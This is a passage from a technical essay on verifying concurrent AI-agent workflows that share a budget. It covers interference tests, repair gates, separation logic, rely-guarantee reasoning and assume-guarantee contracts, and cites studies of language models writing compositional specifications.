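In words, if a run so far could still be completed under each rule separately, it can be completed under both together. Two supervisors that each always leave a way to finish will also do so together if and only if their sets are nonconflicting. In the refund example, "pay" is in the right-hand side of the equation but not the left, because the only complete day that both rules accept is "refund, close".

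Pure prohibitions never conflict in this sense, because the agent can always satisfy them by stopping early. A conflict can arise only when at least one rule requires the agent to complete something, and business workflows have many such rules.

The nonconflicting condition is stronger than ContrAgent's consistency test, which requires only one trace that satisfies all the contracts. The rules here pass that test because the agent can refund and then close, but an agent that pays the bill first still gets stuck. Agent-C checks at every call whether a compliant continuation exists, so if given both rules, it should block the payment, leaving the money for the refund. This works because it checks the two rules together, which separate checks for payments and refunds would not do.

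Reasoning about components jointly takes much more computation as their number grows. *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* (2005) proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any supervisor can make a modular system meet a global specification. Many problems of verifying supervisors are also PSPACE-complete.

A real deadline is harder still, because midnight arrives whether or not the agent has paid. Ramadge and Wonham call such events uncontrollable and include machine breakdowns among their examples. "The refund goes out by midnight" is a safety property, but a check that can only block actions can't make the agent pay. Schneider notes that not every safety property has a monitor that can enforce it. If the agent has already spent the 60, a person has to decide whether to raise the cap or miss the deadline.

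### Checks that repair an action

Many checks can change or add actions as well as allow or block them. A check might reduce an order to fit the budget, replace an outdated price or close a file that a program left open. The simple result about conjunctions doesn't apply to these checks.

In *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker give an example with two policies for a program. One closes any files that the program leaves open, and the other logs everything the program does with files. If they run in parallel, the log omits those closings because the first policy performed them rather than the program.

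Their remedy is a test that a compiler can apply before the program runs. For each policy, let R be the set of actions it regulates and E the set of actions it may suppress or insert. Two policies may run in parallel only if E₁ ∩ R₂ and E₂ ∩ R₁ are both empty. The file and logging policies fail this test because the file policy inserts closings, which the logging policy regulates. A programmer can instead put the policies in sequence, so that the second works on the output of the first. This makes the outcome definite, but the programmer has to choose the right order. The log is complete if the file policy comes first, but it still lacks the closings if the logging policy does. *PoCo*, a later policy language, lets policies react to the actions that other policies insert and uses static analysis to resolve conflicts.

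Besanson studies a related problem in agents that buy stock for a shop. Each order goes through three checks, which he calls gates. The authority gate compares the order's value with a limit, the resource gate compares its predicted cost and carbon emissions with budgets, and the evidence gate checks the data behind the order. If the evidence gate finds a faulty unit price, it substitutes a trusted one. This changes the order's value, so the other two gates have checked an order that the agent will no longer place.

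Besanson calls this remediation-induced control coupling. Let ρᵢ be the repair that gate Gᵢ makes. Gates Gᵢ and Gⱼ are coupled under ρᵢ if the repair changes Gⱼ's verdict on some action a that the agent could reach, that is, if Gⱼ(a) ≠ Gⱼ(ρᵢ(a)).

Running each gate once is unsound if the gates are coupled. In one simulated order, the faulty price gave a value of 31.06, which was below the authority limit of 35.54, so the order passed. The agent then spent 40.02 at the corrected price, which was over the limit. A faulty price that is too high can also make a gate hold back an order that would be fine after the repair. In one run of 10,164 decisions, a single pass let through 239 orders that broke the limit. That rate doesn't carry over to real systems, because Besanson deliberately set each limit between the faulty and the corrected value.

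Two repairs can also interfere with each other. Besanson let the resource gate reduce an order to the largest quantity that fits both budgets, and compared the two possible sequences of repairs at 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets. The results differed at 86 of them. In one case the order was for 10 units, the recorded price was 5, the true price was 10 and the cost budget was 60:

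- Correcting the price first raises the cost to 100, so the resource gate cuts the order to 5 units, which cost 50.
- Applying the budget first leaves the order at 10 units, because they seem to cost 50. Correcting the price then raises the cost to 100, well over the budget.

The finding applies only to these two repairs, and other repairs might give the same result in either order. Besanson argues that when the order does change the result, it is part of the company's policy, and that someone should write it down and keep it under version control.

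### Repair, then check everything again

Besanson's solution is to make the repairs in a fixed order, recalculate everything that depends on them, and then run every gate again on the repaired action, including the gate that made the repair. The most restrictive verdict wins. Besanson shows that any action the agent then carries out satisfies every gate, under seven assumptions:

1. Each gate always gives the same verdict on the same action, evidence and state.
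2. The repairs end after a bounded number of steps.
3. Substituting trusted data a second time changes nothing further.
4. The substituted data passes the evidence gate.
5. The system recalculates every value that depends on a repair.
6. Every relevant gate examines the final version of the action.
7. Nothing changes the relevant state between the final check and the action.

An audit of 30 simulated runs found no executed order that violated a gate. The simulations used an open retail dataset with planted errors and no language model, so they test the mechanism but not how it performs with a real agent. The re-check would also catch the order for 100 in the example above. If the repairs ran in the wrong order, the shop would then get no stock instead of 5 units, but it would stay within budget.

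Besanson describes earlier work by Pinisetty and Tripakis on when several enforcement monitors remain correct when combined in series or in parallel. Besanson asks a similar but narrower question, whether a verdict remains valid after another check has changed what the verdict was about.

With three or more repairs, the second assumption is hard to guarantee because one repair can make an earlier one necessary again. Besanson leaves open when the repairs end and whether they always produce the same result.

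The fourth assumption requires only that the substituted data passes the gate, which wrong data can do. In the simulations, the evidence gate took its trusted prices from recent prices it had accepted. Some planted errors were too plausible for any gate to detect, so they were added to the trusted prices, and the gate later used them to "repair" other orders. This happened about 15 times per run in the daily ordering workflow. When Besanson made the system wait for three consistent readings before trusting a price, the average fell to 0.2 per run. Running the three gates together didn't help with these errors, because a combination of checks detects only what at least one of them detects.

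An agent that runs several workflows at once can easily break the seventh assumption, as the interleaved payment and refund did. So rechecking a repaired action doesn't protect the budget if another workflow can spend from it in the meantime.

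## How can one correct workflow break another through shared state?

The payment example failed because the refund workflow spent money after the payment workflow had checked the total but before it acted on the result. This is called interference, which happens when one workflow's action makes false something that another workflow's proof relies on. *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) gives a general test for interference. The paper is about parallel programs, but the test works for any workflows whose steps can interleave.

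### An assertion between every two steps

The test builds on a logic that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. Its basic statement is the Hoare triple

{P} S {Q}

which means that if P is true before S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. S can be a whole program or a single step. P and Q are assertions, meaning statements about the state at one moment.

We can find what must be true before a step that changes a value by substituting the new value into the condition that should hold afterward. Payments should end with sA + sB ≤ 100, and its last step is sA := sA + 60. So (sA + 60) + sB ≤ 100 must hold before that step, which simplifies to sA + sB ≤ 40, the condition the check establishes.

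Writing an assertion before and after every step produces a proof outline. Here are the outlines for both workflows:

| | Payments | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | {sA + sB ≤ 100} | {sA + sB ≤ 100} |
| Step | Check that sA + 60 + sB ≤ 100, otherwise stop | Check that sA + 45 + sB ≤ 100, otherwise stop |
| Assertion | {sA + sB ≤ 40} | {sA + sB ≤ 55} |
| Step | sA := sA + 60 | sB := sB + 45 |
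| Assertion | {sA + sB ≤ 100} | {sA + sB ≤ 100} |

Each column is a correct proof about one workflow running alone. But two triples that are each true may not combine into a true triple about the pair. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) gives a small example in which x starts at 0. A program that adds 1 twice ends with x = 2, and so does a program that sets x to 2. If they run in parallel, the second program may set x to 2 between the two additions, and x ends at 3. Owicki and Gries therefore proposed combining the programs' full proofs, including all the intermediate assertions, rather than just the triples.

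### The test on payments and refunds

Take any step T of one workflow that writes to the state, and any assertion R in the other workflow's outline. Let pre(T) be the assertion just before T in its own outline. The test is whether

{R ∧ pre(T)} T {R}

is a true triple. In words, if R is true and T is about to run, R must still be true after T has run. The outlines are interference-free if every write in each workflow passes this test against every assertion in the other. Each assertion is then true whenever its workflow reaches it, however the steps interleave, and both final assertions hold at the end.

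Refunds has one write, sB := sB + 45, and its outline guarantees a total of at most 55 just before it. Payments has three assertions to test it against:

| Assertion in the payments proof | Total before the refund | Total after the refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check: total ≤ 100 | At most 55 | At most 100 | Passes |
| After the check: total ≤ 40 | At most 40 | At most 85 | Fails |
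| At the end: total ≤ 100 | At most 55 | At most 100 | Passes |

The second test fails because the refund can take the total from 0 to 45, which is more than 40. This failure points to a bad run in which payments passes its check, the refund raises the total to 45, and payments then adds 60, making 105. The tests in the other direction give the same pattern. The payment can take the total from 0 to 60, but after its own check refunds relies on a total of at most 55.

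### Why the test looks at proofs and not at runs

Before 1976, people usually argued about parallel programs by imagining the different orders in which the processes might run. Owicki and Gries thought this made it too easy to miss a case. They expected testing to miss many errors too, since a particular clash may not occur in any test. A proof outline is a fixed list of assertions that one can work through mechanically. For two workflows of ten steps, each with ten assertions and five writes, 100 checks of a write in one workflow against an assertion in the other cover all 184,756 possible orders.

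Because the test is about proofs, it can fail even when every run is fine. Owicki and Gries give the example of a counter x that starts at 0, to which one process adds 1 and another adds 2, each in a single uninterrupted step. The obvious proof for the second process is {x = 0} add 2 {x = 2}, and the first process falsifies x = 0. Yet x always ends at 3. The remedy is to weaken the assertions until they allow for the other process:

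- {x = 0 or x = 2} add 1 {x = 1 or x = 3}
- {x = 0 or x = 1} add 2 {x = 2 or x = 3}

Now all the tests pass, and 3 is the only value that satisfies both final assertions. So when a test fails, either the program is wrong or the proof is too strict. In the payments example, the program is wrong because the run that ends at 105 can happen, so rewriting the assertions won't help.

The test can also pass when one workflow changes what another does. Suppose a third workflow handles refunds that bounce, and its only effect on the budget is to lower sB when the money comes back. If the total was at most 40 before such a step, it is at most 40 afterwards, so the step passes against every assertion in the payments proof. The step may well change the outcome, because a payment that would have failed its check can now go through, but the payments proof still holds. Brookes and O'Hearn, in *Concurrent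 Separation Logic*, stress this distinction between interfering with a thread (here, a workflow) and interfering with its proof.

Whether one workflow breaks another depends on what the other's proof assumes about the shared state. Lowering the recorded spending is harmless to a workflow whose proof assumes only that spending stays under a limit, but it would break a month-end report whose proof assumes that the total doesn't change.

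### Making the check and the spending one step

Owicki and Gries's notation includes a statement, await, that can make several steps indivisible. Nothing else runs between those steps, so the assertions between them don't need testing. If payments checks the total and spends in one indivisible step, the troublesome assertion, total ≤ 40, no longer needs testing. That leaves only total ≤ 100, which is asserted before and after the combined step. The step preserves it because it adds 60 only if the total is at most 40 at that moment. If refunds is changed the same way, every test passes and the cap holds in every interleaving.

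Await is only a notation for proofs, and Owicki and Gries considered it too powerful to implement efficiently in general. Real systems use narrower tools such as locks and database transactions.

For an AI agent, it matters a lot which steps run as one indivisible operation. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models an agent's operation as a read, a period of seconds to minutes in which the language model generates its decision, and a write. In Khan's constructed example, one agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the 14th. The booking would have been correct only if the date had stayed the same throughout the drafting. Making that entire period indivisible would keep every other workflow waiting, so it is probably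 better for the booking tool to recheck the date and make the booking in one indivisible step, after the model has made its decision.

Even a single addition may run as a separate read and write, and another workflow can act between them. The example keeps separate records, sA and sB, so each has only one writer. If both workflows updated one shared total, both might read 0, and then one would write 60 and the other 45. The record would end at 45 or 60, although 105 had gone out. This is called a lost update, and Khan reproduced a silent one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

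### Variables that exist only for the proof

Some correct workflows have no interference-free proof that uses only their own variables. In a simplified version of an example from *The Ghosts of Empires* (Schüssele, Zumkeller and colleagues, 2025), two threads each add 1 to a shared whole number x, which starts at 1 or more and should end at 3 or more. Each thread's proof can assert only x ≥ 1 before that thread's addition, because the other thread may not have added anything yet, and therefore only x ≥ 2 afterwards. Together the two proofs establish x ≥ 2, but not the required x ≥ 3.

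What's missing is a record of who has already added. So introduce two auxiliary variables, d₁ and d₂, which start at 0. Each thread sets its own to 1 in the same indivisible step as its addition. Now

x ≥ 1 + d₁ + d₂

is true throughout, and each thread's addition preserves it. At the end d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1, so x ≥ 3.

Auxiliary variables, also called ghost variables, appear only in assignments to auxiliary variables. They never affect a decision or the value of an ordinary variable, so one can delete them after the proof and the result still holds for the original program. But they make the proofs less separate. The second thread's proof now mentions d₁, which records how far the first thread has got, so a change to the first thread may mean revising both proofs.

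Lamport calls finding suitable assertions and auxiliary variables "a difficult art" in *Control Predicates Are Better Than Dummy Variables For Reasoning About Program Control*, and makes some proofs easier by letting assertions refer directly to the point another process has reached. Schüssele and colleagues automate much of the work. Their program takes a proof that an automatic verifier has found by considering all interleavings, identifies which facts about the order of events the proof uses, and produces an Owicki-Gries proof with ghost variables for those facts. The result is compact and easy to check independently, but the verifier must still analyse all the threads together first.

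### What the method can and can't prove

With auxiliary variables, the method is relatively complete for partial correctness. Partial correctness means that the result is right if the program finishes. Relative completeness means that every true triple of this kind has a proof, provided that one can prove the necessary facts about the data, such as the arithmetic. So if a set of workflows stays within its budget in every interleaving, it can be proved with some set of assertions. Lamport points out that in the worst case one can attach the same global invariant to every point of every process, although this defeats the purpose of splitting up the proof.

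Owicki and Gries also extended the method to prove that parallel programs finish. For each loop they used a decreasing quantity, as in other liveness proofs, and added the condition that no other process may increase it. Apt, de Boer and Olderog discovered that this condition isn't enough when they tried to prove the extension sound in *Proving Termination of Parallel Programs*.

Their counterexample translates easily into office work. Two workflows are clearing one queue of tickets. On each pass, a workflow writes its own name in a shared "assigned to" field, then looks at the field again. If its name is still there, it closes a ticket. If not, it writes its name once more and starts the next pass. Either workflow alone would empty the queue, and neither ever adds a ticket, so the 1976 condition holds. Yet they can go on forever:

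1. The first workflow writes its name, and the second overwrites it.
2. The first looks, finds the wrong name and writes its own again.
3. The second looks, finds the wrong name and writes its own again.
4. Both start the next pass with the queue as long as before.

The proof that each pass closes a ticket relies on the name still being there, and Owicki and Gries's extension never tested that assertion for interference. Apt and colleagues offer two repairs. One adds the assertions about progress to the outline, so the ordinary interference test covers them. The other requires that no step in the loop increases the quantity and every path through the loop contains a step that lowers it. The flaw doesn't affect safety properties such as the spending cap, but it does affect a promise that the agent will eventually pay every approved invoice.

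### How many tests there are

Suppose an agent has n workflows, each with k assertions and w writes. Every write has to pass against every assertion of the other n − 1 workflows, so the number of tests is

n(n − 1)kw.

If 20 workflows have ten assertions and five writes each, testing every workflow's writes against the assertions in the others' proofs takes 20 × 19 × 50 = 19,000 tests. A twenty-first workflow of the same size adds 2,000 more, half to test its writes against the old proofs and half to test the old writes against its proof. Anyone who later rewrites one of the 21 workflows has to repeat up to 2,000 tests.

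This quadratic growth is much milder than the exponential growth in joint states, but it is a burden even for small systems. Andronick, Lewis and colleagues used the method in *Proof of OS scheduling behavior in the presence of interrupt-induced concurrency* on eChronos, a small commercial operating system that runs in medical devices, among other things. They proved that the running task is always the one with the highest priority among those ready to run. The system has about 500 lines of C code, and the proof at first produced thousands of conditions to check. To make this manageable, they modelled which interleavings the hardware permits, proved several invariants separately and combined them, and automated many of the checks. They proved the property for a model of the system and left proving that the C code matches the model for later work.

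An automatic solver could probably complete 19,000 tests of simple arithmetic easily. Writing the assertions and revising them when tests fail will probably take people more time.

### Lists of what each workflow reads and writes

Most of the tests are trivial, because a workflow can't make an assertion false if it never writes to anything the assertion refers to. Listing what each workflow writes and what its proof refers to identifies these tests. If nothing one workflow writes appears in another's proof, every test of whether the first breaks the second's proof passes automatically.

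If only three of the 20 workflows touch the budget and the other workflows share no state, at most 300 of the 19,000 tests remain. If each of the three writes to the budget once and has three assertions about it, the number falls to 18.

Hoare had already used this idea in 1972, in a rule for completely disjoint programs, where no program changes a variable that appears in another. Their separate proofs can be combined without change, and running the programs in parallel gives the same result as running them one after another.

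Ruling out interference between processes that share only some variables can be nearly as easy as when they share none. In Owicki and Gries's example Findpos, two processes look for the first positive number in an array, one checking the even positions and the other the odd. Each records the lowest position where it has found a positive number, and stops when it has passed the smaller of the two records. Checking which variables each process uses leaves only one test in each direction. Both tests pass because each process only ever lowers its own record.

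An AI agent's write list is the easier one to get, because the agent changes things through tools, and engineers can log and restrict what each tool does. What a language model has relied on is harder to know. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) built a server that records which pieces of shared data each agent fetches. On the main test workload, with GPT-4o-mini, the requests made in a single step covered only 26.1% of the data that the agents referred to in that step. Counting everything an agent had fetched during the session raised the figure to 99.8%. But the test measured this against the agents' own reports of what they had used, which were unreliable. A second language model judged 32% of the claimed uses to be false, and a human annotator judged 49% to be false. Khan puts the coverage of genuine reads below 70%.

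It is safer to list everything that was in an agent's context during the session, even if most of it made no difference. An unnecessary item only leads to some extra tests, but a missing item means that somebody skips a test that might have failed.

### Separation logic

Lists of names can miss a conflict when one thing has two names. A drafting workflow might write to "latest version" while a legal workflow relies on "Smith contract", and the lists would show no overlap even if both names led to the same file. Programmers have the same trouble with pointers, which are variables that hold a memory address, because two pointers can hold the same address.

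*Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) explains a logic that O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed for this problem. It adds a connective, P ∗ Q, which is true if the state can be split into two separate parts, with P true of one and Q true of the other. If x and y are addresses, "x holds 3 ∗ y holds 3" implies that x and y are different addresses, while an ordinary "and" would allow them to be the same.

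The rule for running two programs in parallel is then very short. From {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, one may conclude

{P₁ ∗ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}.

Interference tests are unnecessary because each program works only on its own part of the state. Brookes and O'Hearn note that the rule would be unsound with "and" in place of ∗, because one program could then change the state that the other's proof describes.

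Under a second rule, the frame rule, if {P} S {Q} holds, then so does {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R} for any R about a separate part of the state. This supplies the frame condition that the instruction to delete foo.txt and bar.txt needed. A proof about those two files alone carries over to a disk with a million others, without anyone having to list them.

The parts of the state can be smaller than a single variable. Two programs can sort the two halves of one array in parallel, although both write to the same array. Similarly, two workflows could update different customers' records in one table.

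Payments and refunds share a budget, so they can't divide the state between them. Brookes and O'Hearn's logic handles this by attaching an invariant to a lock. A program that takes the lock may assume the invariant and may break it temporarily, but must restore it before releasing the lock. If the invariant is sA + sB ≤ 100, and each workflow holds the lock while it both checks the budget and spends, then each can be proved correct without mentioning the other. A twenty-first workflow that follows the same rule needs its own proof but no tests against the other 20.

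The right to use something can also pass from one program to another. In Brookes and O'Hearn's example, one process puts the address of a piece of memory into a buffer and another takes it out. The sender still knows the address, but its proof no longer allows it to use the memory. Similarly, an agent's drafting workflow could give up its right to use an invoice when it passes the invoice to an approval workflow. The drafting workflow then couldn't change the amount after a manager had approved the invoice. The invoice number would still be in the language model's context, so something outside the model would have to enforce this rule.

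### Writes that nobody modelled

The interference test covers only the writes included in the models. Apt and Olderog consider it a drawback of the method that the test requires all the components to be explicitly given. A company can't test today's proofs against workflows it plans to add next year. Rely-guarantee reasoning addresses this by testing each proof against a stated limit on what other components may change.

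Some writes also come from outside the verified system. The eChronos proof assumes that applications never change the operating system's variables. The hardware has no memory protection, so the system can't enforce this, but one can check an application's code in advance. An agent's budget may be open to outside changes too. If an employee issues a refund of 45 by hand from the bank's website, the total can reach 105 even though every workflow has passed every test. If nobody enters that refund in sA or sB, the record will still show 60.

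## Can a workflow be verified against promises about what the others will do?

A workflow's safety properties can be verified against promises about what the other workflows will do. For example, a company can verify its payments workflow today against a written promise about how the other workflows, including those added next year, may change the shared state. The method works if the promises match and no promise depends on another in the wrong way.

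### Rely and guarantee conditions

In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, Jones (1983) added two clauses to a program's usual precondition and postcondition. A rely condition describes the changes other programs may make to the shared state, and a guarantee condition limits the changes the program itself may make. Both compare an earlier state with a later one. A prime marks the later value, so x′ = x means that x hasn't changed, and t′ ≤ t means that t hasn't risen. Both conditions must be reflexive and transitive, because the other programs may take no steps or many between two steps of this one.

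The programs fit together if, for every two different programs i and j,

guarᵢ(σ, σ′) ⇒ relyⱼ(σ, σ′).

In words, j must tolerate every change that i may make. The programs also may not rely on more than can be assumed about the surroundings of the whole system. If employees can also issue refunds by hand, a rely condition that nobody else spends is false. The method can't detect this, but it requires someone to write the assumption down.

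The original payments workflow needs the total to stay at or below 40 between its check and its spending, so it has to rely on sB′ ≤ sB. Refunds can't guarantee that, because it exists to raise sB. A designer can see the conflict in two lines of specification, before anyone has written either workflow. Jones's main argument against the test of Owicki and Gries is that it comes after the programs and their proofs are complete, when a failure can undo finished work.

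The method also needs fewer checks. With 20 workflows of ten assertions and five writes each, the interference test took up to 19,000 checks. With rely and guarantee conditions, each workflow needs ten checks that its assertions survive any change its rely condition allows, and five that its writes obey its guarantee. That makes 300 checks for all 20 workflows, plus 380 to match each guarantee against the other workflows' rely conditions. A twenty-first workflow adds 55 checks instead of 2,000. Someone who rewrites a workflow without changing its conditions repeats only the 15 checks for that workflow.

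Jones shows an extreme case with a version of Findpos, Owicki and Gries's array search. Any number of tasks look for the first suitable position in the array, and they share a variable t, which holds the lowest one found so far. Each task relies on t never rising, and guarantees that it changes t only by lowering it to a suitable position. Since all the tasks have the same conditions, a single proof that the guarantee matches what the others rely on covers any number of them.

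In Jones's other example, one program records which items are equivalent by linking them into trees, while a second keeps shortening the trees to speed up lookups. The second guarantees never to change which root an item leads to, and the first guarantees to change links only at the roots. Jones found that they needed much less coordination than expected. But Jones had to loosen the first program's specification, which had said that exactly one link changes, because the second program may change other links in the meantime. A workflow that tidies an agent's memory could run beside other workflows in the same way if it never changed the answer to a lookup.

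Changing how the data is stored can also invalidate the proof that the tasks fit together. When Jones replaced t with two variables, one per task, each task began to rely on the other not changing its variable. Nobody could have stated that condition while there was only t, so Jones had to redo the proof. An agent's owners would have to do the same if they split one budget record into two.

### A quota for each workflow

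Payments and refunds can avoid their conflict by dividing the budget, with 60 for payments and 40 for refunds. Payments then checks only whether its own spending would stay within 60. Other steps may come between this check and the spending without doing any harm, because no other workflow writes to sA. (Two sessions of the payments workflow running at once would bring the old problem back.)

With fixed quotas, neither workflow needs to assume anything about the other's spending. That changes if each has an emergency mode that lifts its limit when the other has overspent. Payments can then promise sA ≤ 60 only if sB ≤ 40, and refunds can promise sB ≤ 40 only if sA ≤ 60. Each promise depends on the other, so the reasoning looks circular. Taken as plain if-then statements, the two promises don't even imply the cap. If sA = 70 and sB = 50, both conditions are false, so neither promise is broken,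 but the total is 120, which is over the cap.

An induction on the steps of the run shows that the agent can never get there:

1. At the start, sA = 0 and sB = 0, so both limits hold.
2. Suppose both limits hold after n steps. If payments takes the next step, sB doesn't change. Since sB ≤ 40, the promise applies and sA ≤ 60 afterwards.
3. If refunds takes the next step, the same argument applies with the names exchanged.

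Neither workflow can be the first to overspend, because the other would have stayed within its limit until then, and each was verified to stay within its own limit under that condition. Both limits therefore hold after every step, and the total never exceeds 100.

The argument requires each promise to cover one more moment than its assumption. Payments, for example, must promise that for every n, if sB ≤ 40 at moments 0 to n, then sA ≤ 60 at moments 0 to n + 1. Without the extra moment, the circular argument can fail. Suppose a batch job posts both workflows' spending at once and takes the state from (0, 0) to (70, 50). If the promises were only that sA ≤ 60 whenever sB ≤ 40 at the same moment, and vice versa, this step would break neither promise.

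Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy gave a rule of this kind in 1981 for processes that exchange messages. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport later proved a general version, in which a component must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its surroundings keep the assumption.

### Why the circle fails for liveness

Suppose an order has two flags, one set by a credit workflow and one by a stock workflow. Both start at "no". Each workflow repeatedly copies the other's flag into its own.

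In the first example, each of two workflows has the safety promise "my flag stays at no as long as the other has stayed at no". Both promises are true, and the induction correctly shows that neither flag ever changes.

Now take a pair of liveness promises: "if the other flag eventually becomes yes, mine eventually will too". These are also true, since each workflow keeps copying. Yet the order waits forever, even though circular reasoning from the promises would suggest that both flags eventually become yes. The induction fails here because a promise about "eventually" isn't broken at any particular step, so neither workflow is ever the first to break its promise. This is a version of an example that Abadi and Lamport use.

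Liveness promises can still be combined if they don't depend on each other in a circle. If the credit workflow promises to decide within a day whatever happens, and the stock workflow promises to act once credit has decided, the order gets an answer.

### What quotas cost

The quotas block a refund of 45 even on a day when the payments workflow has spent nothing and the agent has the full 100 available. Ramadge and Wonham's result implies that no purely local check can protect the cap without blocking some refunds that would fit under it.

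The loss grows with the number of workflows. If 20 of them share the budget equally, each gets 5, and none can pay the bill of 60.

Quotas can move during the day, but the order of the steps matters. Payments must first lower its limit from 60 to 55 and then tell refunds to raise its limit from 40 to 45. In between, the limits add up to 95, which leaves 5 unused but is safe. In the opposite order, they would briefly add up to 105. If the message is lost, the 5 stays unused. If refunds receives the message twice and acts on it both times, the limits add up to 105 permanently, so refunds has to recognise duplicates. Payments also can't pay its bill of 60 until it gets the 5 back.

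### Workflows that wait for each other's messages

Jones's rules don't handle deadlock, in which each program waits for another and none can continue. Workflows that exchange messages deadlock easily. Suppose a refunds workflow sends a request, waits for approval, pays the customer and then sends a receipt. An accounts workflow receives the request, waits for the receipt and then sends the approval. Each can finish if it receives the messages it needs, but when they run together, both stop after the request.

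Wil van der Aalst studied this problem in the late 1990s for business processes that cross company boundaries. The usual correctness condition for a single workflow, called soundness, requires that the workflow can always still finish, that nothing is left over when it does, and that every task can occur in some run. He showed that workflows that are each sound can still get stuck when connected.

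*Inter-operability of Workflow Applications* (Kindler, Martens and Reisig, 2000) proposes a local check for soundness. The companies first agree on a diagram of the messages they will exchange and their order. Each company then checks its own workflow against the diagram. If every workflow passes, the connected system is provably sound. No company has to show its workflow to the others, so the details can stay confidential.

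In the refund example, the agreed order would be request, approval, receipt. The accounts workflow fails its check because it waits for the receipt before it sends the approval, and its owners can find this out without seeing the refunds workflow. The agreed order also makes promises of progress acceptable here. Each workflow's promise is to send a message once the earlier ones have arrived, so no promise depends on a later one and induction along the diagram works.

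For an AI agent, the check would cover only the messages in the diagram. The agent might also write a note to a shared file that another workflow later reads, so the company would have to block such channels or add them to the diagram.

### Where the assumptions come from

Someone has to find promises that are strong enough to verify one workflow but weak enough for another workflow to keep. In ContrAgent, for example, users write an assumption into each contract by hand. Deployed systems have failed because such an assumption was false.

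If we know the global property and all but one of the workflows, we can sometimes calculate what the missing workflow has to guarantee. In contract theory, a contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of runs that satisfy the assumption and G is the set that satisfy the guarantee. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), a component satisfies the contract if each of its runs in A is also in G. One contract refines another if its assumption is no stronger and its guarantee is no weaker.

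*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) applies an operation called the quotient to delegation. Given a contract C₁ for the whole and C₂ for the part that exists, the quotient C₁/C₂ is the least demanding contract for the missing part that makes the whole satisfy C₁. The formula is

C₁/C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂)),

where ¬ means all other runs, and G₂ includes every run in which the assumption A₂ fails.

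Suppose the whole agent must keep sA + sB ≤ 100 in every run, and payments promises sA ≤ 60 if sB ≤ 40. The formula then requires refunds to keep sB ≤ 40 in every run, whatever payments does. The conditional promise that worked in the induction doesn't satisfy the quotient, because the quotient compares sets of whole runs and doesn't use the fact that one workflow has to overspend first. The quotient's requirement is stricter, but it avoids circular reasoning.

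Such calculations are easy for limits on amounts and much harder for rules about the order of events. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) notes that an existing tool, Pacti, handles linear arithmetic but not temporal formulas. To the authors' knowledge, no method existed for computing the composition or quotient of temporal contracts in terms of the components' interface variables. The paper studies the problem for one restricted class of formulas.

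Another approach is to search for an assumption automatically. The rule is usually the simpler one without a circle. Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "component C guarantees G if A holds". Then

⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨R⟩ and ⟨R⟩ C₂ ⟨G⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ C₁ ∥ C₂ ⟨G⟩.

A learning algorithm proposes R, and a model checker tests both premises. If C₂ can violate G even under R, the algorithm strengthens R. If C₁ does something that R forbids, either this leads to a real violation of G, or R was too strict and the algorithm relaxes it.

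Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke evaluated assume-guarantee reasoning in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2008). They tried every way of splitting each example system in two, with two different verifiers, and then enlarged the systems. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than checking everything together in only a few cases, and then only a slightly larger one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to save computation by splitting a proof. But the comparison covers only a single verification, and a company that keeps adding workflows also benefits from not having to redo the old proofs.

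Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, had somewhat more success with invariants. One of their case studies is two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several databases either all accept a change or all reject it. A coordinator asks each database whether it is ready, then orders a commit or an abort. The proofs are linked by a formula R, which states that the coordinator orders a commit only if every database has reported that it is ready, and never orders both a commit and an abort. The coordinator's proof establishes R, and the databases' proof assumes R to show that no two databases disagree. Once a tool has found an invariant for each component, these invariants together form an invariant for the whole system.

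In the full version of the protocol, the network can lose and delay messages, so it counts as a third component. Finding an invariant took 34.82 seconds for the whole system, compared with 15.44 seconds for the databases, 30.43 for the network and 6.13 for the coordinator when each was searched separately. Run in parallel, the separate searches finish about four seconds sooner than the whole-system search, but one after another they would take 52 seconds. The times also leave out the hardest part, splitting the system and writing the linking formulas, which Dardik and Kang did by hand. Their stronger evidence is a protocol used at MongoDB. They found an invariant for it semi-automatically by working on its components, and to their knowledge no automatic method could handle the protocol as a whole.

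### Can language models write the promises?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can write specifications that hold across several functions. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, has 400 programs of two to five functions each, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A function's contract states what the function requires from its callers and what it ensures in return. In 300 of the programs, the functions form a chain in which each passes its output to the next. The other 100 have more complicated connections without loops.

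On earlier benchmarks of single functions, the models produced programs that passed the verifier more than 58% of the time. On the chains, the best model succeeded on only 2% of programs with eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%.

The preliminary version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), describes how the team removed the contracts from working, verified programs and asked the models to write them again. In a typical failure, a function correctly added up the digits of a number, but the model left out the promise that the result is never negative. The next function needed a non-negative input, so the verifier rejected the program, although neither function had a bug. Problems of this general kind accounted for 39% of the 900 failures the team analysed in that version.

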